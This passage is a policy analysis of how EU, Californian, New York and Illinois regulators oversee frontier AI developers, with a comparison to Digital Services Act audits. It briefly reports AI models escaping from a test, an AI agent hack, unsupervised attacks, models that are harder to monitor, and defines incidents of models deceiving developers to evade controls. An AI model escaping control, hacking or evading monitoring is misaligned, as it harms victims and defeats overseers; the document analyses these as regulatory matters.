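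Before August 2026, the AI Office discussed providers' risk assessments and safeguards informally in "technical compliance dialogues". It planned to continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues after gaining formal powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Informal contact worked better with some companies than with others. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about the cyber risks of its Mythos model. Anthropic reportedly said the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the AI Office would ensure access to Mythos after August if it needed it, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

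By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The approach of formal powers may have helped persuade Anthropic, though it might have agreed anyway. An ENISA test differs from an AI Office evaluation under Article 92, which can support an order to reduce a risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. On safety and security, the AI Office asked how companies protected their models against security threats, allowed independent external tests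 and monitored models after release.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among those companies:

- Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reported that the requests went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.
- The extra questions on Article 55 that Mätzler described would suit both companies, but Mätzler named no recipients.
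- Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reported.
- Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to the two companies to October.

The October requests became public on 14 October, when Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent them after finding the documents both companies had provided voluntarily insufficient. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. These are almost exactly the safety topics of the August requests, so she may have been describing the August round, and the news in October may have been that OpenAI and Anthropic were part of it.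 The AI Office may also have sent them separate requests later.

The difference matters for judging the AI Office. If it wrote to both companies on 24 August, it used its formal powers within about a month of the disclosures, but if it waited until October, it spent more than two months on informal contact over what may be the most serious known failures under the Act.

Meanwhile, the Commission's public statements became harsher. On 11 September, the day researchers published the RubyGems incident, Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission did neither, and a recall might have made little sense for the RubyGems models, since they had escaped from a test.

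In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had reported with Astra before releasing it. The Commission therefore appears to be looking beyond the summer's incidents to the safeguards on current models.

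Whether an incident affected the EU could matter for any enforcement case, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The wiki incident has a clear European connection, since Cornelißen places the site in Graz, Austria, but it is also the one incident without measurable harm. If none of the Anthropic model's three victims is in the EU, the Commission will find it harder to explain why the attack on them is a European matter. The Commission could answer that Anthropic assesses its models once for all markets, and that the same weakness could have led to an attack in Europe.

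On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc's 6 December account quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

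If proceedings open, timing will be another difficulty. All four incidents took place before 2 August 2026, during the year without enforcement. The companies will presumably argue that the Commission cannot punish them for that period, especially since it had promised to assume good faith while signatories were implementing the Code.

This argument would be weaker in two kinds of case. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident apparently continued into September, after the powers took effect. A misleading or incomplete answer to a formal request would also be a new breach, and the Commission could fine a company for it without first proving that the summer's tests fell under Article 55. Both companies may therefore benefit more from answering the November questions carefully than from explaining well what went wrong in July.

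### Who checks what companies report

Stan reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is about two to seven people per provider if there are 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's lead drafters assumed. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. Sending teams of that size to six companies would occupy all 36 staff, leaving nobody to read Model Reports and incident reports.

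The figure understates what the Commission can do, because it can hire outside experts, consult its scientific panel and draw on agencies such as ENISA. But its own staff must still choose the questions, supervise the experts and judge whether the answers are good enough. Each company they oversee employs many more people who know its models well.

Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks support. He called for political backing, resources and technical expertise so that the office could act immediately. Soares also quotes Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, who called the requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

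In November several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They called for the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they also urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

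The incidents give this criticism some support. Outside researchers, rather than the AI Office, made the wiki and RubyGems incidents public, and OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident. But OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew. Self-reporting works some of the time, but the Commission cannot tell from the number of reports it receives how often companies fail to report.

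In September, before the letter appeared, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down AI development. The AI Office also states that it has built the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. Both statements concern the ability to act once a problem is known, but the letter asks how the Commission would discover a problem that a company has missed or concealed.

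The AI Office could start with spot checks, which even a small unit can manage. Each year it could select a few claims from each provider's Model Report and ask to see the original test logs, or have outside experts repeat the tests. To check incident reporting, it could request a provider's internal security log for one randomly chosen month and compare it with the reports the provider filed. Because providers would not know the month in advance, they would have reason to keep complete records all year.

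## Disclosure and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication than the EU, where most of a company's safety documents stay with the AI Office. The three states require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois act's framework duty starts a year later. From 2028, the Illinois act also requires an annual independent audit, which California, New York and the EU do not require.

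The three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. There is no federal equivalent, although members of Congress put forward several bills on frontier AI in late 2026. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling.

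### Who has to comply

The laws apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU threshold. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have systemic-risk duties in the EU unless it successfully contested them, but would have none under these state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, while the state laws include no such power.

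Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic information at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty sections cover only large developers, so a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue could neglect these duties without risking those fines.

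A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
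- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must always examine, or hacking under human direction. Suppose that the invented company Halden is a large developer and that its model H1 took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In Halden's main cyber scenario, five criminals use H1 to break into company networks. If they supervise the attack, it apparently falls outside all three laws, however much damage it does. It could be covered if they gave H1 a target and left it to work alone.

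### What developers publish

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards, review before release or extensive internal use, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and incident response. New York's law requires this description to be "in detail", a phrase the other laws do not use.

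The company only has to describe its approach to outside evaluators. The laws don't require it to hire any or define independence, so Halden could apparently write that it uses outside testers "where appropriate". The EU Code requires outside testing for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

A release report is due by the time the company makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Every frontier developer has to give details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of:

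- their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps they took under the framework.

A company can put all this in its system card. In Illinois the summaries must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare models and check claims.

The laws do not specify how long a summary must be, and they do not require sample outputs, error margins or a description of elicitation. A few sentences for each risk might be enough to comply.

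The rules on redaction are better. A company can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years. The Code has no such requirement for its public summaries. However, leaving an awkward result out of a short summary does not count as redaction, so the company does not have to explain the omission.

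### What the states receive in confidence

The state laws cover unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. They define a frontier model without regard to whether it has been placed on the market, and the framework they require must address risks from internal use, including a model circumventing human oversight. If the internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 took more than 10^26 operations to train, it is a frontier model under California's law, regardless of what EU courts decide about research models.

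Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. In New York, the state must agree to the other schedule. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. The summaries are exempt from public records laws.

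The usefulness of a summary of "any assessment" depends on the assessment itself. If Halden's framework promises only one review of internal use a year, officials may learn nothing new in the other three quarters. The Commission can test the model, but none of the three laws expressly gives state officials that power.

New York's office may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would be a cheap improvement, and would especially help the 47 states that have no such law and would otherwise see only what companies publish.

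### Incident deadlines and fines

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
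| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Code sets a 24-hour deadline, though Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* compares the 24-hour rule to the Act.

New York and Illinois look stricter than the EU for most incidents, but far fewer events count. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

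- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied H1's weights and nobody was hurt, the Code would give Halden five days to report the theft, but none of the three states would require a report for the theft alone. Without an injury or catastrophic damage, the states would have required a report of the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in the way just described.

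In the earlier example, Halden learns on 1 October 2027 that a customer used H1 to break into a hospital. Halden's report under the Code is due on 3 or 6 October. If the customer was directing the attack, the state laws would apparently not require a report even if a patient died, because nobody had lost control of H1. If the customer had lost control of H1 and it had injured a patient, Halden would have until 4 October to report the incident in New York and Illinois, and until 16 October in California.

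The state reports are also shorter. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the laws requires a root cause analysis, although New York's office can consider adding rules on information after an incident.

A company can be fined for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) gives California's version of these penalties, in which the fine depends on the severity of the violation. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, even a $3 million fine is only 0.01 percent of that revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but large developers probably have more to fear from the publicity.

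### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this is the first US law to require such audits of large AI developers. Cooley (2026) interprets the law as reflecting the view that companies should report on their own safety programmes and also have outsiders verify them.

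The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but payment must not depend on the result.

The law does not define "financial interest". Owning Halden's shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract is less clear. Friendships and past jobs do not automatically disqualify an auditor, though the report must disclose conflicts of interest. The law sets up no licensing scheme for auditors, and the developer picks its own, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

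The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for auditing company accounts, but standards for auditing frontier AI are still only proposals, such as AVERI's assurance levels. One auditor could spend two weeks reading policies and another could spend four months checking test logs, and both could claim to meet the standard. The law gives the state agency no express power to define the standard more precisely by regulation.

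The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal use, misleading statements and redactions. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether Halden met the 72-hour deadline, except perhaps where Halden's framework promises to meet it. The omission is odd because Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if the federal audits cover incident reporting.

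The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make theft less likely but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. The law does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor could compare Halden's records with its promises but might have no right to repeat a test whose result looked suspicious.

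**The report.** It must include:

- whether the company "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed these;
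- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but under the law this access is also "with redactions." Another section exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. However, the audit section does not require the company to provide them. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows what the company removed. Legislators could easily correct this by giving the attorney general confidential access to the full report.

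The Illinois law also sets no deadline for audit reports and does not specify the period an audit covers, although it does specify when a company must start hiring auditors. Because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audits, an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the framework to examine. Halden released H1 in June 2027, before that duty began, so H2, due in February 2028, would be the first release that an auditor could compare with a framework required by Illinois law.

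After a bad report, the attorney general would have to sue to obtain a fine, using the report as evidence that the company had broken its framework. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the effect of the audits remains to be seen, including whether the public versions will influence businesses that buy or sell products built on the models. Customers may influence developers more than the state does. A bank that uses H2 could make a clean audit a condition of its contract, and losing that contract could cost Halden more than $3 million.

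### One evaluation in four sets of records

Suppose that in spring 2028 Halden has an outside laboratory test H3, a more capable model than H1 that all three state laws cover. The results are the same as for H1. H3 completes 26 of 40 hacking tasks without safeguards. Six attacks succeed in April, and none succeed on 60 new tasks in May, after Halden improves the filter. Suppose also that in Halden's scenario H3 attacks without supervision and could do more than $1 billion in damage, so the risk counts as catastrophic.

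| Record | Who reads it | What it must contain | What the reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release report in the three states | The public | Summaries of the assessment, the results and the outside laboratory's role | That Halden accepts the cyber risk, and roughly why |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | State officials | Any assessment of the risk from Halden's own use of H3 | Whether Halden sees a danger inside the company, but probably little about criminals |
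| Illinois audit report | The public and the state, with redactions | Whether Halden followed its framework, and any material deviations | Whether Halden applied its own 5 percent limit after the failure in April |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | Methods, elicitation, all relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation | Whether the tests were good enough to justify the release |

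Halden might publish the sentence "An outside laboratory tested our cyber safeguards on 60 tasks, and no attack succeeded." Readers would not learn that an earlier filter had failed, or that H3 could do most of the tasks without a filter. An attorney general could argue that the omission was misleading. Halden would probably reply that it acted in good faith and described the filter it released. The laws exempt statements that are both honest and reasonable.

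The AI Office would see the April failure and could question the 5 percent limit itself. The Illinois auditor could see the failure in the test logs but would have no legal ground to object to the limit as long as Halden had kept to it. However, the auditor's signed conclusion would be public, while the AI Office has no duty to publish its opinion of a Model Report.

### Enforcement so far

California acted first, with a formal investigation over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced it in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law.

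California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The central claim is that a lack of safeguards led to the AI agent hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

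Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53. It does not depend on whether a company broke a promise in its framework, so it could be more useful against a developer whose framework is vague. It also meant California was in court while the European Commission was still asking OpenAI for information. But these are accusations, and a court has yet to decide whether a failed test can be a public nuisance.

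New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office, DIGIT, has opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January. They must name their main owners and contacts and share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois has similar rules, and both states can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register.

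The state laws provide for no official testing, so oversight will depend heavily on insiders. Illinois protects safety staff who report a violation or a substantial danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California also protects such staff. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so the state's new unit will depend more on published documents and on what other states discover.

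### Disclosure and self-written promises

California adopted a disclosure law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

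There is a good case for the lighter approach. Before these laws, a company could drop a voluntary safety policy whenever it became inconvenient, but now it can be fined for breaking or misdescribing the policy. Customers, researchers and rival companies can compare frameworks, which puts pressure on the companies with the weakest ones. According to SB 53's findings, not all developers had been reporting consistently or in enough detail, which a disclosure duty addresses directly.

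The objection is that companies write the promises the law holds them to. According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for their plans (California State Assembly), and the final law sets no limit on acceptable risk either. A developer that promises outside tests for every model and misses one would break the law, while a developer that promises none would comply. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

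Companies can also weaken their commitments before disclosing the change. Under the Californian and New York laws, Halden could raise its cyber tier from 50 to 60 percent on 20 May 2027, release H1 on 1 June without the extra safeguards, and publish the change and its reasons as late as 19 June. Under the Code, the AI Office would have the new Framework by 27 May, so it could object before the release, though it could not veto it. The states could prevent this by requiring companies to publish any weaker threshold before relying on it.

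On balance, the objection is right about the risks that companies accept, and the Illinois audits will not change that. It is less convincing about honesty, because the ban on misleading statements applies even to a company with a weak framework. The laws' effects will also depend on how officials apply them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and beyond.

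New York has the most room to improve its rules without a new law, because its office can consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could start by requiring every release report to include the number of tasks, the results with and without safeguards, and how much time and access outside evaluators had. For H3, this would take about five lines, and readers would learn that the model completed 65 percent of the hacking tasks without safeguards.

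## Comparison with risk assessments and audits of online platforms

The first AI audits in Illinois will begin in 2028, but the largest online platforms have published independent audits every year since 2024. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, requires these audits and yearly assessments of "systemic risks". The results suggest what may happen when AI companies assess their own risks and hire auditors to check their compliance.

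### The yearly cycle

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them, while national authorities supervise smaller ones. Companies with a designated service, such as Facebook, TikTok or Google Search, go through the same cycle:

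1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the systemic risks from the design, operation and use of its service at least once a year. It must also do so before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes measures against the risks, such as changing how it recommends videos.
3. Under Article 37, it pays an independent auditor to check at least once a year whether it has met its duties. These cover advertising and complaints as well as systemic risk.
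4. If the audit is not entirely positive, the company has a month to state how it will follow the recommendations, or why it will not.
5. Under Article 42, it publishes the audit report, its reply, the risk assessment and its safeguards within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential information from the public versions but must give the Commission the full ones.

### The rules for auditors

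The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. The company must give them access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. Auditors choose their own samples and justify the sample size in the report. Each audit period starts when the previous one ends, whereas the Illinois law does not specify a period.

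For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply. "Positive with comments" is therefore milder than a qualified opinion on a company's accounts, which signals a material problem. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

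An auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. These services include testing the company's content moderation for internal purposes. Under a similar rule for AI, the laboratory that tested the safeguards of Halden, an invented company, could not audit Halden in the same year, because it would be checking its own work.

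When reviewing a risk assessment, the auditor must examine whether the company identified risks diligently and tested its assumptions with the people most affected. The auditor must also consider whether the safeguards are effective, partly by comparing the risks before and after the company introduced those safeguards. These questions are demanding, but the auditor draws its criteria from benchmarks that the company supplies, and needs to test algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary.

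### What the published opinions show

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers audits by KPMG and its competitors.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
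| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of conclusions on individual duties that were negative | 11% | 6% |

One failure is enough for a negative overall opinion, so the share of such opinions barely changed even though negative conclusions on individual duties almost halved. If an auditor judged 50 duties and each had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 percent. Failures tend to cluster at the same companies, so the real chance is lower, but readers still learn very little from a negative overall opinion. Under the Illinois law, the auditor instead judges whether a developer "substantially complied", which avoids this problem but requires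 the auditor to decide which failures matter.

The fall from 11 to 6 percent may also overstate the improvement. The three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 percent in both years, so the figures apparently leave out duties that auditors declined to judge. A company could therefore lower its share of negative conclusions by replacing an auditor that reached them with one that gives no conclusion.

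For the duties on systemic risk, the 2025 audits looked like this:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, such as recommendation systems | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors readily approved the companies' record-keeping, which is easy to check, but had many more comments on the assessments themselves. They were harshest on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision; 43 percent of the conclusions on that duty were negative.

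### Why auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties. The Commission was already investigating all four platforms, and the auditors argued that it might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert traces this approach to guidance from an industry group, the European Contact Group, and suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

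The gaps went well beyond systemic risk. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY did not judge for Facebook, including one on the safety of minors, and finds no legal basis in Article 37 for leaving them unjudged. The audit rules allow an auditor to give no conclusion if it explains why it could not reach reasonable assurance. But an open investigation is a weak explanation, because EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and an investigation is, if anything, a reason to test more.

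FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X showed that auditors could reach conclusions despite an investigation. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties.

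X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. But the change meant that the second round of audits contained no criticism like FTI's.

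### How deep the checks went

Where auditors did reach a conclusion, they mostly checked procedures. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds behind the risk ratings, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them or reached its own view of the risks. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in reports that they gave no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithms. This is a major omission because algorithms largely determine what users see.

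The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, which the rules required EY to attach to its report, states that EY will not provide legal interpretations. EY instead used Meta's own definitions, such as a 72-hour limit for handling a complaint without "undue delay". This approach checks whether a company met its own reading of the law. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let users label commercial content. All eight passed, although their auditors had understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

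Holznagel acknowledges that the reports revealed useful information, including these internal definitions. Outsiders can now argue about whether 72 hours is reasonable.

### What the risk assessments left out

Civil society groups have found little improvement in the assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed the rounds from 2023 to 2025 and identified five major gaps. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reports the Center's conclusion that the assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate.

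The clearest omission is Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to turn photos of real people into sexualised images. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the results included at least 23,000 images of children. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

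Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The argument is convincing because users could create the images and share them in the same place. If a company can leave a product out of its assessment, it can produce a reassuring report no matter how carefully it assesses everything else.

Platforms now give more attention to generative AI. In the third round, which was still incomplete in December 2026, Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treated such imagery as a risk from content made elsewhere.

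### How the Commission has used the documents

By the time of KPMG's analysis, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information, mainly about systemic-risk assessments, and 15 of these led to investigations. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu for a poor risk assessment (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

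The Commission compared Temu's assessment with outside evidence. An independent organisation bought products on the site and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Customs and market authorities supplied further data. The Commission did not name an audit report among its main evidence, and Temu had not published one by December 2025.

The Commission has taken the same approach in other cases. In its preliminary findings against Meta, it called the company's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes the Meta case. The Commission also criticised the risk assessments of four pornography sites, including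 Stripchat.

Stripchat was the only platform with a fully positive audit in 2025. A customer or regulator who had relied on that audit would have had reason to reconsider within months because of the Commission's findings, although these are preliminary and may concern a different period or rest on different evidence. At Pornhub, another of the four, FTI by contrast found for two years in a row that the company did not comply with its duty to protect minors.

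The Commission opened its investigation of X over Grok in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December. An important question is whether Grok's image functions required an assessment before launch because they were likely to have a critical impact on X's risks. A clear answer would help define when platforms must assess a new AI feature separately rather than wait for the next yearly report.

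*EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that DSA fines had reached €870 million by December 2026. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million, with X's fine concerning transparency duties. The Temu case took 19 months from formal opening to fine. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and took as long, it would decide in August 2028, when the models involved would probably be long out of date.

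### The two Acts compared

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but they mean different things by it.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Models with the most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Systemic risk | Harm from a service's design, operation or use, for example to minors, elections or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |
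| Timing | Every year, and before launching critical features | Before release, with later updates under the Code |
| Public access | Assessment, safeguards, audit and reply, with redactions | A summary under the Code, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Independent audit | Compulsory every year | Not required |
| Outside researchers | A legal right to request data | Free access to the model under the Code, for evaluators the company selects |
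| Highest fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A chatbot that gives teenagers bad dieting advice could create a systemic risk under the DSA, even if it runs on a weak model. It probably would not under the AI Act, because the danger does not depend on the most advanced capabilities. A model that helps design a biological weapon could create a systemic risk under the AI Act even if only 1,000 people used it.

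The Commission also receives the information at different times under the two regimes. The AI Office normally gets a Model Report by the day the model is released, although the public may never see it. Companies publish their DSA assessments, but often more than a year after writing them. Early confidential filing followed by later publication would inform the regulator promptly and still give the public access.

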